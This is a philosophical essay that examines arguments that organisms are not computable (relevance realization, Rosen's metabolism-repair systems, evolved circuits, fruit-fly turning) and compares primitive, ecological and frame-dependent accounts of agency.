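Several biologists and philosophers hold that no computation could fully capture an organism. We can test this claim against evidence and proof without deciding what it would imply about agency. A finite table can list the responses of any organism that lives for a limited time and registers finitely many differences in its surroundings. Anyone who denies that organisms are computable must therefore reject one of these conditions or mean something else by "computable".

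### Relevance realization

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no one could list the differences that matter to an organism. They rely on the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, the rules define every possibility in advance. Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), a podcast interview with the paper's first author, gives the example of chess, which has an astronomical number of possible moves but whose rules determine which ones are legal. Organisms live in a large world, where cues are scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and no set of rules specifies which of them matter.

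Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to work out what the problem is. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization, which means picking out the features of a situation that matter for the organism's goals. Which features matter depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. For example, water is like syrup to a tiny paramecium, which has to drill through it, while a porpoise hardly notices the viscosity. They argue that every living thing, including bacteria, can realize relevance, but that algorithms cannot because someone else has supplied the categories in which they work.

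They give several reasons why no algorithm could do this in a large world. Nobody can list all the features that might matter, and there may be infinitely many, since one can divide even a small patch of surroundings more and more finely. The features that do matter have no property in common across all situations, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. Nobody can derive from general principles how the features of a particular situation will relate to one another. Treating the task as a search leads to a regress, because an algorithm needs a defined space to search, and defining that space is another search problem that needs a space of its own.

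Jaeger and colleagues conclude that relevance realization cannot be completely formalised and is therefore not algorithmic. Because agency depends on relevance realization, they conclude that agency is not computational either. They accept that programs can imitate parts of the process, but they think some part will always be missing.

### From "no complete model" to "not computable"

The weak step is inferring that a process is not algorithmic because nobody can completely formalise it. This does not follow, because the limits on what people can write down don't determine whether the process itself is algorithmic. A function can be computable even if nobody will ever know which procedure computes it.

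The regress shows that an organism cannot frame every problem by searching through options it has already defined. But many computable processes are not searches. Rainwater runs down a hillside without comparing possible channels, and a program can calculate where it will go. The regress is therefore a good argument that organisms do not frame their problems by carrying out this kind of search. Whether a computation can model what they do is a separate question, as it is with the Watt governor.

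The paper's simplest example also suggests that relevance realization can be computable. Jaeger and colleagues count a bacterium's swimming toward nutrients and away from toxins as basic relevance realization, but they also describe it as an evolved automatism with very little flexibility. The cell's receptors determine which substances affect it, and short formulas for tumbling rates describe its swimming fairly well. The individual cell may be as computable as a thermostat even if the hard part, finding out that sugar matters, took place over countless generations, because the process that resists formalisation would then be evolution.

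Jaeger and colleagues compare their argument with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent formal system contains enough arithmetic, and a procedure can list its axioms, then the system can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statement. They ask why we should expect to formalise the world completely if we can't do so for mathematics. But Gödel had exact definitions of a formal system and a proof, and he showed how to construct such a statement. Nobody has defined a complete model of an organism with the same precision, or identified a behaviour that every such model must leave out.

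Even in logic, an incomplete theory can be computable. One example is a theory about at least two points in a fixed order, whose only other assumption is that there is another point between any two. It is incomplete because it does not settle whether there is a first point. Yet a step-by-step procedure can determine whether the theory implies any given statement about the order of the points.

By 2026 Jaeger was presenting the claim mainly as one about models. In the Brain Inspired interview, he says that computational models are useful in biology but always incomplete, because a living system can do things that nobody put into the model. He applies this to a thought experiment in which engineers replace a person's neurons one at a time with artificial devices. In his view, they could never fully list what a neuron contributes, because that depends on its history and on the cells around it.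 He leaves open whether the replacement is possible and says that someone would have to try it to find out.

This version is more plausible, but it applies to much more than organisms. For example, no model of a thermostat includes the possibility that a moth might get stuck between its contacts. The thermostat's specification seems complete only because people have agreed to ignore most of what could happen to it.

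Jaeger thinks a deeper difference is that a machine's rules are fixed, while an organism makes up its rules as it goes along. He acknowledges that some programs rewrite their own rules, but points out that a further fixed rule must govern the rewriting. The same could be true of organisms. A cell that makes a new kind of receptor changes how it will respond to sugar, but it does so through chemical reactions that obey the same laws before and after.

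Jaeger could reply that the laws of physics also leave something out. In the interview, he describes them as models, very good maps that should not be mistaken for the world. But physical laws apply to thermostats as well as cells, so he would still have to show that whatever they leave out matters more in organisms.

The paper also argues that evolution is open-ended. New organisms create new ways of life for others, so nobody could list all the possibilities in advance. This may well be true, but a short program can also keep producing new patterns that depend on earlier ones, without anyone having listed them.

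### Computational accounts of relevance

Many people who reject computational accounts of the mind are enactivists, who hold that cognition arises from an organism's bodily engagement with its surroundings. But Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands point out that *The Embodied Mind*, a founding book of this approach, illustrated its notion of autonomy with a computer model called Bittorio, a ring of simulated cells that all follow one simple rule. Under this rule, certain disturbances switch Bittorio between two stable configurations, which lets it distinguish an odd number of these disturbances from an even number.

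Bittorio's own organisation therefore determines which disturbances make a difference to it. The book makes clear that such a simple model has no meaningful experience, and Jaeger could add that its programmers chose the ring and the rule. The example shows only that a system's selective response to its surroundings can be computable.

In *Predictive processing and relevance realization*, Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke (2022) go further and explain relevance using predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions are wrong. (Vervaeke is also one of Jaeger's co-authors.) On their account, an input becomes relevant when the brain gives it more weight, and the brain gives more weight to inputs it can predict with small or quickly shrinking errors.

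For example, suppose an animal judges the distance to food by both smell and sight, and weights each sense by one over the square of its typical error. If smell is typically off by 1 metre and sight by 2, smell gets 80 percent of the weight and sight gets 20. If the light improves and the typical error of sight falls to half a metre, sight gets 80 percent. The relevance of each sense changes with the situation, and simple arithmetic determines the change.

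Jaeger and colleagues object that predictive processing doesn't explain how an animal got its particular senses, where its goals come from, or what justifies its initial expectations. Bayesians often reply to the last point that initial expectations stop mattering once there is enough evidence, but Jaeger and colleagues doubt that life stays the same for long enough to gather it.

These demands for a fuller explanation are fair, but they do not show that the missing parts are incomputable. Natural selection could have supplied the first senses, goals and expectations, as the same paper says it did for the bacterium. The paper also argues, correctly, that an algorithm given several ways of framing a problem and a rule for choosing among them still has only one larger frame. But an animal's inherited senses and ways of learning could also amount to one very large frame.

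### Rosen's metabolism-repair systems

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen offered a more mathematical argument, which he began to develop in the late 1950s. He represented a cell as a metabolism-repair system. Metabolism, f, turns a material a into a product b. The machinery that does this wears out, so a repair process, Φ, has to use b to make more of it. Since Φ wears out too, a third process, β, has to replace it. In symbols,

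f(a) = b,

Φ(b) = f,

β(f) = Φ.

If replacing β required a fourth process, the series would never end. Rosen avoided this by letting the product b also do the work of β. This is possible if b, together with what a repair process makes from it, is enough to identify that process. The cell then makes everything that produces anything inside it, although materials and energy still come from outside. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation, after Aristotle's term for whatever produces a change. In *Life Itself* (1991), he argued that no machine can have such closure, and that a living system must therefore have a model that no Turing machine can simulate.

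A computation can easily satisfy the three equations by themselves. One example uses arithmetic on a clock with five hours, 0 to 4, so that 3 + 3 = 1. The metabolism fₖ adds k to its input. The repair process Φₘ turns a product b into the metabolism that adds b + m. The product b, acting as β, turns fₖ into the repair process whose number is k − b. Suppose the system has f₁ and Φ₃, and takes in the material 2. Metabolism turns 2 into 3. The repair process turns 3 into f₁, because 3 + 3 = 1. The product 3 turns f₁ into Φ₃, because 1 − 3 = 3 on this clock. Each part comes from the others through addition and subtraction alone.

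In *A category theoretical argument against the possibility of artificial life* (2006), Chu and Ho found that some of the central notions in Rosen's proof were ill defined, and concluded that the proof was wrong. A. H. Louie replied in *A living system must have noncomputable models* (2007) that Chu and Ho had used the wrong definition of a mechanism. Rosen defined a mechanism as a system whose models can all be simulated by a computer.

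Even if Louie is right about the definition, the conclusion in his title is weak, because a system can have one incomputable model and still behave computably. If a model may contain any real number, a physicist could use an uncomputable number for a pendulum's length in metres. A model with the length rounded to the nearest billionth of a metre would predict the pendulum's next swing just as well for any practical purpose.

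Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, expressed Rosen's closure in the λ-calculus, a formal language that can define exactly the functions that Turing machines can compute. Its functions can take other functions, or even themselves, as inputs, and any circular definition of the form x = F(x) has a solution that a program can construct. Mossio and colleagues concluded that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating closure. They left open whether closure captures everything important about life, and whether a richer definition might create real obstacles to computability.

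In *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, Gatherer and Galpin (2013) built a working model of Rosen's system in a language for simulating biochemical networks. The model reached stable states under some starting conditions and reaction rates. They acknowledged that they still lacked a formal demonstration of computability, and that the model's faithfulness to Rosen's system could be questioned.

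Jaeger and colleagues accept that the λ-calculus can simulate Rosen's system, but they argue that it misses what the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr calls the starting problem. A cell's processes build one another, so none can begin unless the others are already there. Hofmeyr also replaced Rosen's diagram with one closer to a real cell. In his version, metabolism makes the components, conditions inside the cell allow them to fold and fit together, and transport across the membrane maintains those conditions.

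A program can also reproduce the starting problem. Suppose each of three components forms only if the other two are present, and all three slowly break down. A simulation that begins with only one component will never produce the others, while one that begins with enough of all three can keep going. Real cells avoid the problem in the same way, by inheriting working parts from a parent cell. Computability requires only that the simulation calculate the right results, not that it build a physical cell.

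The paper is not entirely consistent about what Rosen's argument would show. Its main text says that, if he is right, biological organisation refutes the claim that every physical process is computable. But a footnote in it says, as Mossio and colleagues do, that computability is not the issue, and adds that the issue is whether organisms can be formalised. In the Brain Inspired interview, Jaeger says that Rosen's diagram did not fit real cells and that people misunderstood his conclusion. On Jaeger's reading, Rosen meant only that nobody can capture everything such a system might do in the future. This is again the claim about models, which closure does not establish.

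### Circuits that depend on their chips

Some of the evidence for incomputable mechanisms comes from electronics. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to configure 100 cells in one corner of a reprogrammable chip until they could distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. The circuit had no clock to synchronize its parts. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them.

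Garvie and colleagues, including Thompson and Husbands, extended this approach to individual transistors in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020). They evaluated each candidate circuit by connecting a real chip to a simulated robot, and the successful controllers then guided a physical robot to a target. These are the circuits Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands cite, and simplified copies failed to reproduce their behaviour.

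In further experiments, Garvie and colleagues made the circuits less dependent on any one area of the chip by selecting those that worked in several areas. To test whether the copies failed only because they left out physical details, such as temperature and the electrical effects of neighbouring transistors, researchers could add these details to a simulation one at a time and see whether it improved.

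To distinguish organisms from algorithms, Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that computers keep hardware and software as separate as possible, while in organisms the two are inseparable. The evolved circuits are also inseparable from their hardware, since nobody can simply copy their "software" to another chip. But they do not make or maintain themselves as organisms do, so this inseparability is not unique to living things.

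Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also discuss networks of living nerve cells grown on a grid of electrodes, which can copy information and transfer it to other networks. That task is computable, but they find it much less obvious that the underlying mechanism is, because the networks are so noisy and complex. Noise and complexity make a mechanism hard to model, but neither shows that no program could compute its states or their probabilities.

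### Spontaneous turning in fruit flies

Maye, Hsieh, Sugihara and Brembs (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, studied why an animal's behaviour varies even when its surroundings stay the same. They attached fruit flies to a meter that recorded their attempts to turn left or right, and let them fly in place for half an hour. Some flies saw only a uniform white background, so they had no visual cue for when to turn. If their turns came from simple random noise, the intervals between turns should have followed a familiar pattern.

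Very long intervals between the flies' turns were too common for a turn to have been equally likely at every moment. For example, if turns were equally likely at every moment and intervals averaged 2 seconds, only about one interval in 22,000 would last longer than 20 seconds. Suppose instead that no interval is shorter than 1 second and the chance of one lasting longer than t seconds is 1/t². The average is still 2 seconds, but one interval in 400 will last longer than 20. The flies' turns resembled this second pattern, which also appears in the movements of other animals.

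Maye and colleagues also tried to forecast a fly's turning from other parts of its own record. Their method fits a formula to past moments and gives each one the weight

w = e^(−θd/D),

where d is how much the fly's behaviour at that moment differed from its present behaviour, and D is the average difference. If θ is zero, all past moments count equally, and the same linear formula applies throughout. If θ is larger, the forecast relies mostly on moments when the fly was behaving in a similar way. Forecasts improved with θ above zero, which is a sign of a nonlinear process. Maye and colleagues concluded that the variability comes from unstable, nonlinear circuits in the fly's own brain.

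This is good evidence that flies do more than react to their surroundings, as Potter and Mitchell's criterion of endogenous activity requires. It is not evidence that flies are incomputable, because very simple computable rules can also be nonlinear and unstable. One such rule replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, then 0.92, then 0.29, and after ten steps about 0.15. Starting from 0.201, it gives about 0.99 after ten steps. An observer who could not measure the starting number very precisely would soon be unable to forecast the result, even though the rule is computable. If anything, the improved forecasts of the flies' turning reveal regularities that a computation can use.

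### Why no finite record can show incomputability

A program can reproduce any finite record by listing it, so no experiment on an organism can rule out every program. Even if a device really displayed the halting function h, we could not establish this by testing it. If it displayed 1 for some Turing machine, we could confirm the answer by running the machine until it stopped, but running the machine could not confirm a 0, because it might always stop later. We could sometimes prove that the machine would never stop, but a program could still reproduce any finite number of confirmed answers from a list.

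Better evidence could come from a well-tested physical theory that implied incomputable behaviour. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the wave equation can turn a computable starting state into an incomputable one. But their starting wave is not smooth, and the result concerns the wave's exact values. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands note that all proofs of undecidability in physics rely on some form of infinity, such as unlimited precision. The proofs are sound, but they apply to models, and nobody has shown that these infinities exist in nature.

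A successful simulation of an organism is useful evidence that a computation captures the organism's mechanism, especially if the simulation predicts responses to new situations. It cannot prove that the organism would remain computable if it lived forever.

### Randomness and irruption theory

Randomness is the most familiar candidate for a non-computable process in organisms. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands work on the assumption that phenomena such as radioactive decay are physically non-computable. If this is true and similar events affect nerve cells, those events might help an organism to act, or they might only add noise.

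Randomness is useful to a bacterium because it cannot aim at sugar. But the bacterium would climb the sugar gradient just as well if the directions it takes after tumbling came from a long, varied list written in advance. Similarly, a zigzagging hare is harder to catch as long as the fox can't predict its turns, even if someone with more information could.

A proposal often traced to the philosopher William James gives chance a similar role in free will. Random events bring options to mind, and the person then chooses among them. On this model, the choice is her own because of how she selects an option, so a computable source of varied options would work equally well.

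Jaeger and colleagues say that agency rests less on randomness than on how an organism maintains itself. In the Brain Inspired interview, Jaeger adds that an agent causes its own behaviour and could have done otherwise. He argues that even bacteria must sometimes have done something unexpected, or natural selection would have had nothing to work on. But mutation can explain such behaviour without giving any individual cell a choice. If a copying error alters a receptor, the cell's descendants will behave differently, even if each does exactly what its machinery determines.

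Froese (2023), in *Irruption Theory*, connects unpredictability to agency more directly. He proposes that an agent's motives affect its behaviour, and that the physical processes in its body do not completely determine that behaviour. Researchers cannot observe a motive's influence itself, but it should make activity in the nervous system less predictable. Froese calls these effects irruptions and suggests measuring them as entropy. For example, if a group of nerve cells is in each of four states equally often, its entropy is 2 bits. If it is in one state 70 percent of the time and in each of the others 10 percent, its entropy is about 1.36 bits. Froese interprets findings that link action and consciousness to higher neural entropy as signs that the agent is more involved.

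Higher entropy alone is poor evidence of this, because entropy measures how varied the activity is, not where the variety comes from. An implanted device that made nerve cells fire at random would also raise the entropy, but it would probably interfere with what the animal was trying to do. Froese cites artificial-life models in which bursts of arbitrary change help a system reorganise itself more adaptively, but computers usually generate such changes with a computable procedure. The models therefore show that noise can help a system adapt without any motive.

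It is also unclear how a motive could influence the outcome without changing the physical probabilities. Suppose that, according to physics, a rat in a certain bodily state is equally likely to press either of two levers, and it wants the food from the left one. If rats in this state press the left lever 90 percent of the time, the physical probabilities are wrong, and experimenters should be able to detect the error. If they press it half the time, wanting the food has not made them more likely to get it.

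Froese could reply that motives vary even among rats in identical bodily states. Half might want the food on the left and press the left lever 90 percent of the time, while the other half press it 10 percent of the time, so the average would still be 50 percent. But the motive would then have to vary independently of everything in the rat's body, including its hunger, and it is hard to see what would make such a motive the rat's own.

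## Choosing between primitive and context-dependent accounts

Suppose two biologists have the same complete simulation of *E. coli*. They agree on what the cell will do in any gradient, how its signalling works and how it evolved. One says the cell acts when it drifts toward sugar, and the other says it does not. More data would not settle this, so they have to ask what kind of claim they disagree about. "The cell acts" could state a fact about the cell alone or about the cell and its surroundings, or it could be true only by a standard one of them has chosen.

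The word "primitive" is ambiguous. In one sense, a concept is primitive if nobody can define it in other terms. In another, a thing is primitive if it is the simplest form of something, as when biologists call an eyespot a primitive eye. An amoeba's agency could be primitive in the second sense even if philosophers can define agency exactly. Agency might also have no definition even in people, whose agency is not simple.

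An account can also make agency depend on context in two different ways. Agency could depend on an organism's environment, just as whether a key can open a door depends on the lock but not on who is looking. Or it could depend on a describer's choices, just as whether a hill is a mountain depends on how high people have decided a mountain must be.

### Burge's primitive agency

Accounts that place agency in the system itself usually point to how its parts work together. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) describes a common view that this integration gives some living things a special causal power over themselves. The philosopher Tyler Burge gives one of the least demanding accounts of agency in organisms in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009). He thinks agency in its simplest form probably extends to single-celled organisms such as paramecia and amoebae.

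Most philosophers use the word much more narrowly than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "agency" usually denotes the performance of intentional actions. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, gives Donald Davidson as the clearest example of a philosopher who focuses on human beings. Davidson suggested that other animals cannot act because they have no language, and so lack the mental states that action requires. Burge thinks such views make agency far too intellectual.

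Pollon quotes and examines the main passages of Burge's account. Burge starts with behaviour that seems inherently active, such as swimming, eating, hunting, mating and looking after young. If a person's swimming is an action, then so is a paramecium's, at least until someone finds a reason to separate them. Burge says that each example is "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" and comes from the organism's central behavioural capacities, not purely from a subsystem, though he offers this as a guide rather than a definition.

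On Burge's account, much of what happens in a body is not agency. Muscle spasms and the small jumps of the eyes belong to parts of an animal. Sneezing, shivering and a deer's freezing in the headlights belong to the whole animal and are useful to it, but Burge considers them passive because they don't come from its central capacities. He draws similar distinctions for a paramecium. When it eats, it turns its whole body so that the side with the gullet faces the food, and this is the organism's own behaviour. The widening of the gullet is the behaviour of a part, and the passage of proteins through the cell's membrane doesn't involve any unified behaviour of the whole cell.

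None of this requires the paramecium to represent the food. Burge wants to explain how perception could have arisen from simpler relations between organisms and their surroundings, so he cannot assume that every agent already perceives or believes something. He doesn't require flexibility either, and allows that agency at its most basic may be just reaction. Desmond, by contrast, looks for agency only where selection has not fixed the response.

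The weak point in Burge's account is its reliance on "central behavioural capacities", which he never defines exactly. In larger animals, he links them to control by the central nervous system. But the brain stem, which coordinates sneezing, and the hypothalamus, which controls shivering, are both parts of that system. By this test, sneezing and shivering would be actions, though Burge uses them as examples of passive behaviour.

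A paramecium has no nervous system, so something else would have to be central. Pollon considers the nucleus, among other possibilities, and concludes that no straightforward biological reading separates the behaviours Burge calls actions from those he calls passive. (Requiring a nucleus would also exclude *E. coli*, which doesn't have one.) If "central" only means that the whole cell moves in a coordinated way, all behaviour of the whole organism counts as action. Requiring that an intention control the behaviour would distinguish a deliberate cough from a reflex one, but an intention is a representation, and Burge was trying to do without representations.

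A defender could reply that people often identify a kind of thing from examples long before they know what the examples share. People recognized water from samples for thousands of years before chemists discovered its composition. Biologists might likewise discover later what swimming and hunting have in common. Pollon answers that this reply makes the account trivial, because the account would be compatible with whatever biologists found.

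That is a little too harsh, since examples can turn out not to form a single kind, as when jade proved to be two different minerals. Burge's account would fail in the same way if the swimming of a paramecium and of a fish had nothing in common that a sneeze lacks. But until he says which discoveries would count against his account, his criterion gives little help with a disputed case like the bacterium.

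Pollon's own proposal is easier to apply. On his account, an organism shows basic agency when it moves through its environment toward the best overall place to be, given several features that matter to it and often compete. His examples include the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia*. The account excludes sneezing and shivering because they don't take the animal anywhere, but it also excludes much of what people do. Walking to the fridge for a drink, Pollon's standard example of a human action, fits the account well. Signing a letter at a desk is just as clearly an action, but it doesn't fit because the signer stays in the same place.

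### The ecological account

The best place for Pollon to be depends on the organism and its surroundings. The philosopher Denis Walsh and Fulda build a theory on this sort of relation, using three concepts to describe an agent: goals, a repertoire and affordances. A goal is a state that the system tends to reach and keep across varied conditions. The system's repertoire is the range of things it could do. An affordance is anything in its situation that helps or hinders it in using that repertoire to reach its goals. An agent is a system that favours some responses in its repertoire over others because of what its situation affords.

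For a bacterium in a sugar gradient, the goal is nourishment, the repertoire is runs and tumbles of various lengths, and the affordance is the sugar, which can nourish the cell. The cell therefore makes longer runs when the concentration rises. Whether the sugar is food depends on the cell as well as on the molecule. If two strains share a dish and only one can digest a certain sugar, the same molecules are an affordance only for that strain.

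Fulda concludes that agency is a property of the bacterium and the glucose together, not of the bacterium's internal organisation. His account is therefore context-dependent, but the context is the bacterium's surroundings, not an observer's description of them, since glucose feeds the cell whether or not anyone calls it food.

The account is also primitive in that it does not define agency in other terms. Fulda acknowledges that its concepts are circular, since he defines a goal partly by how a system responds to affordances, and an affordance partly by the system's goals. He compares this with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing, which physicists understand through its connections with other large-scale properties such as density. Honey, milk and water all have viscosity despite their different molecules. No particular number of molecules makes something a fluid, and Fulda similarly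 expects agency to have clear and borderline cases but no strict dividing line.

The comparison with fluids shows that a concept can be scientifically respectable without a definition in terms of small parts. But it has the same weakness as Ball's comparison with melting ice, because physicists can measure viscosity and nobody has a comparable way to measure a goal. Until someone does, circular definition is a greater problem for agency than for fluids.

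Fulda has a good argument against identifying an organism's goals with whatever keeps it in existence, as the tradition of Barandiaran and colleagues does. An animal that tries to catch an insect and misses has failed, but it doesn't die, so it can have goals that its survival doesn't depend on. The same is true of a bacterium that misses one patch of sugar.

Fulda's account runs into difficulties over how far agency extends. He finds the same pattern in neutrophils, white blood cells that chase bacteria, and even in DNA repair and protein folding. Yet he says a thermostat is not an agent, because its goals come from its designer. A neutrophil chases bacteria for the good of the body it belongs to, so its goal arguably comes from elsewhere too. A folding protein settles into a state of low energy, much as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Calling one of these goals intrinsic and another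 derivative requires an explanation of where goals come from, which the three concepts alone do not provide.

Bacteria are an awkward case for Fulda's account. Experimenters often attract *E. coli* with methylaspartate, which resembles the nutrient aspartate but which the cell cannot digest. The cell climbs the gradient anyway. Fulda could say that the cell has made a mistake by the standard of its own goal, which seems right. But he then has to explain its movement by the chemical's resemblance to aspartate, and a description of the cell's receptors explains the movement equally well.

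Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, defends an ecological account on which simple agents respond directly to what their situation offers them (its affordances). More complex agents respond to how they take the world to be, which may be wrong, and Djedovic regards this as the beginning of cognition. The deceived bacterium does not fit easily into either group. It responds to something that offers it nothing, yet it would be odd to credit the cell with cognition just because two chemicals can trigger the same receptor.

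Djedovic also explains why someone might regard agency as real and not just a convenient way to describe complicated machinery. If a science cannot do without a concept, that is initial evidence that the concept describes something in the world. This principle is reasonable, and it makes the disagreement partly empirical, since DiFrisco and Gawne claim that biologists can do without the concept. It also implies that if biology needs agency to explain why cells gather near sugar, the cells are agents whether or not anyone describes them that way.

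### *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*

Abel and colleagues bring the describer back in. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they approach agency from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to achieve goals through rewards. They published their argument in February 2025. It says that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, which consists of a boundary, a reference object such as a set of causal variables, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. One can write a verdict on a system S as

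V(S; b, c, g, a) = yes or no,

where the four letters after the semicolon stand for these four choices. The verdict is "yes" if, within the boundary b, the system is the source of its action according to c, has a goal according to g, and adapts according to a. Abel and colleagues argue separately that each choice is arbitrary.

Abel and colleagues begin with the boundary between agent and environment. In an example they take from Nan Jiang, a learning program uses a neural network, which processes information in successive layers. An engineer could count all the layers and the program's random number generator as part of the agent, or only the last few layers. If only the last few counted, the earlier layers would belong to the environment, and important quantities, such as the best policy available to the agent, would change. Abel and colleagues claim that nearly all agents have many plausible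 boundaries.

This is true, but it doesn't make a verdict on any one system arbitrary. If a person weighs 70 kilograms and her stick weighs 1, the person with the stick weighs 71, and both totals are correct because they are for different things. A thermostat and a thermostat together with its designers are likewise different systems, and one can be an agent even if the other isn't. Abel and colleagues anticipate the reply that choosing a boundary only selects which system one is talking about, and they say their argument does not depend on the boundary alone.

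The next question is whether the system is the source of its own action. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, so the wall is hardly the source of its own fall. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its movement. Abel and colleagues rely here on *Discovering Agents*, whose procedure for finding agents gives results that depend on the variables in a causal model. They infer that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another does not.

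But some choices of variables are worse than others. Suppose a model of the mouse on the ice records where the mouse goes and where the cheese is, but leaves out how slippery the ice is. An experimenter who uses this model cannot find out whether the mouse would change direction if its steps had different effects. She may fail to detect an agent that she would detect with a fuller model, so her result deserves less trust than one based on the fuller model. Two models may also both be complete enough for their purpose and still disagree, and Abel and colleagues would have a stronger case if they worked out an example.

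Abel and colleagues' third claim is that identifying a system's meaningful goals also requires an arbitrary choice. Almost any system behaves as if it had some goal, as the zero-reward result shows in an extreme form, so an observer must choose a further principle to pick out the meaningful ones.

Evidence can rule out many of the silly goals. If a rock's goal were to roll to the bottom of the hill, it should get round a low wall when there is a gap a metre to the left, but it stays where it is. If its goal were to convince observers that it is a rock, it should do something when an observer begins to doubt it, but it does nothing. A thermostat's goal of keeping a room warm passes tests of this kind. The tests don't settle whether a goal has to be the system's own. People can give reasons for requiring this, but they won't find any by observing the thermostat further.

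On adaptation, Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Suppose a system turns left whenever it sees a red light and right whenever it sees a green one. It adapts each time the light changes if any change in output counts as adaptation, but it never adapts if only a change in policy counts, because it always responds to the same light in the same way. An earlier theorem by Abel and others supports a similar point about all policies.

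The two descriptions don't conflict here. Both observers can accept that the system's output changes while its policy stays the same. They disagree about the word "adaptation", and they can end the disagreement by saying which kind of change they mean. But to decide which kind agency requires, they need a reason beyond this system's behaviour.

### Whether several frames make the choice arbitrary

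So the choice among frames isn't arbitrary just because several are possible. Some frames are incomplete, some involve attributing goals that fail simple tests, and some are about different systems. The choice would be arbitrary only if there were no reason to prefer one of the remaining frames for the purpose at hand. Abel and colleagues show that a describer has to make choices, but they give no argument that those choices are arbitrary.

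Several frames can also give the same answer. The table below keeps the boundary and causal variables fixed and combines two standards for goals with two standards for adaptation. The lenient standard for goals requires only that the system bring about some outcome across varied conditions, while the strict one also requires that failure harm the system. The lenient standard for adaptation accepts any change in output that follows a change in input. The strict one requires experience to cause a lasting change in how the system responds to the same input. The bacterium's signalling is assumed to stay the same.

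| Standard for goals | Standard for adaptation | Rock in a field | Thermostat | Bacterium | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Lenient | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lenient | Strict | No | No | No | Yes |
| Strict | Lenient | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict | Strict | No | No | No | Yes |

The choice of frame affects whether the thermostat and the bacterium count as agents, but not the rock or the dog, so frame-dependence can matter a great deal for one system and very little for another. These four rows do not prove that the dog is an agent on every possible standard, since someone could add a frame in which only creatures with language have goals, and the dog would then fail.

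Abel and colleagues word their separate claims accordingly, referring to "nearly all" agents, to "many" systems and to the existence of some cases. Their main claim, however, covers every measurement of agency. It is defensible if it means only that someone must always choose a standard before giving a verdict. The stronger claim that every verdict changes with the standard would not follow from their premises.

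They describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not define reference frames exactly or give a formal proof, though they suspect that the materials for both already exist. They also leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention is to develop Dennett's intentional stance into a principle that prefers the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. The choice would then no longer be arbitrary, but it could still vary between observers, because a description that is indispensable to a human may be useless to someone who can calculate the behaviour of every molecule.

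### Whether a frame-relative fact can be objective

Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". Agency would then not be an objective feature of anything, a serious loss for them because they are looking for a measurable condition that applies to cells, machines and nerve tissue alike.

The natural reply is that some objective facts are relative to a frame. Suppose a passenger walks toward the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train moves at 30. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. She and someone standing beside the track can both work out both figures. Both figures are objective, so anyone who says she is moving at 12 metres per second relative to the track is wrong.

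A verdict on agency can be objective in the same way. The thermostat is an agent by the lenient standards in the table, and someone who prefers the strict standards can agree that the lenient ones imply this. The verdict should then include its frame, as a statement of velocity does. For example, a biologist could report that a bacterium, considered apart from its ancestors, pursues a goal and is harmed if it fails to reach it, but does not learn from the effects of its own movements.

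The reply meets the objection that frame-relative facts are subjective, but the comparison with velocity makes the frame-dependent account of agency look more developed than it is. Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another by adding or subtracting the frames' relative velocity, at least at everyday speeds, but Abel and colleagues have no rule for converting a verdict by one standard into a verdict by another. Physicists also know what stays the same between frames. In the example, the passenger moves 1 metre per second faster than the train in either frame. For agency, one can list facts that hold whatever counts as a goal, such as how often a cell tumbles, but nobody has shown which of them a theory of agency should treat as basic.

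Velocity also causes little trouble because people rarely need to know how fast something is moving without saying relative to what. Agency is different if something else depends on it. Kagan and colleagues worry that loose talk of agents leads to misplaced moral judgements. Suppose a laboratory's rules gave special protection to any cell culture that is an agent. A report that the culture is an agent by one standard and not by another would be objective and true, but the laboratory would still need to know which standard its rules should use. The facts about the culture are relevant to that choice, but the laboratory would also need a reason connected with the purpose of the rules.

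Kagan and colleagues also have to make such choices, because the class they assign to a device depends on what they count as its state and how long they observe it.

### Three tests of the accounts

The accounts differ most clearly on thermostats, disagreements between two observers, and the effect of learning how a system works.

| Account | Is a thermostat an agent? | What if two observers disagree? | Does learning the algorithm change the verdict? |
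|---|---|---|---|
| Burge | No: it is not an organism | At least one is wrong, unless the case is borderline | Only if it shows that the behaviour comes from a subsystem |
| Fulda and Walsh | No: it has a purpose, but one that comes from its designer | At least one is wrong about the goals or affordances, unless the case is borderline | Not by itself, because many mechanisms can produce the same pattern |
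| Abel and colleagues | It depends on the frame | Both may be right if they use different frames | It can, if the frame judges goals by how useful it is to ascribe them |

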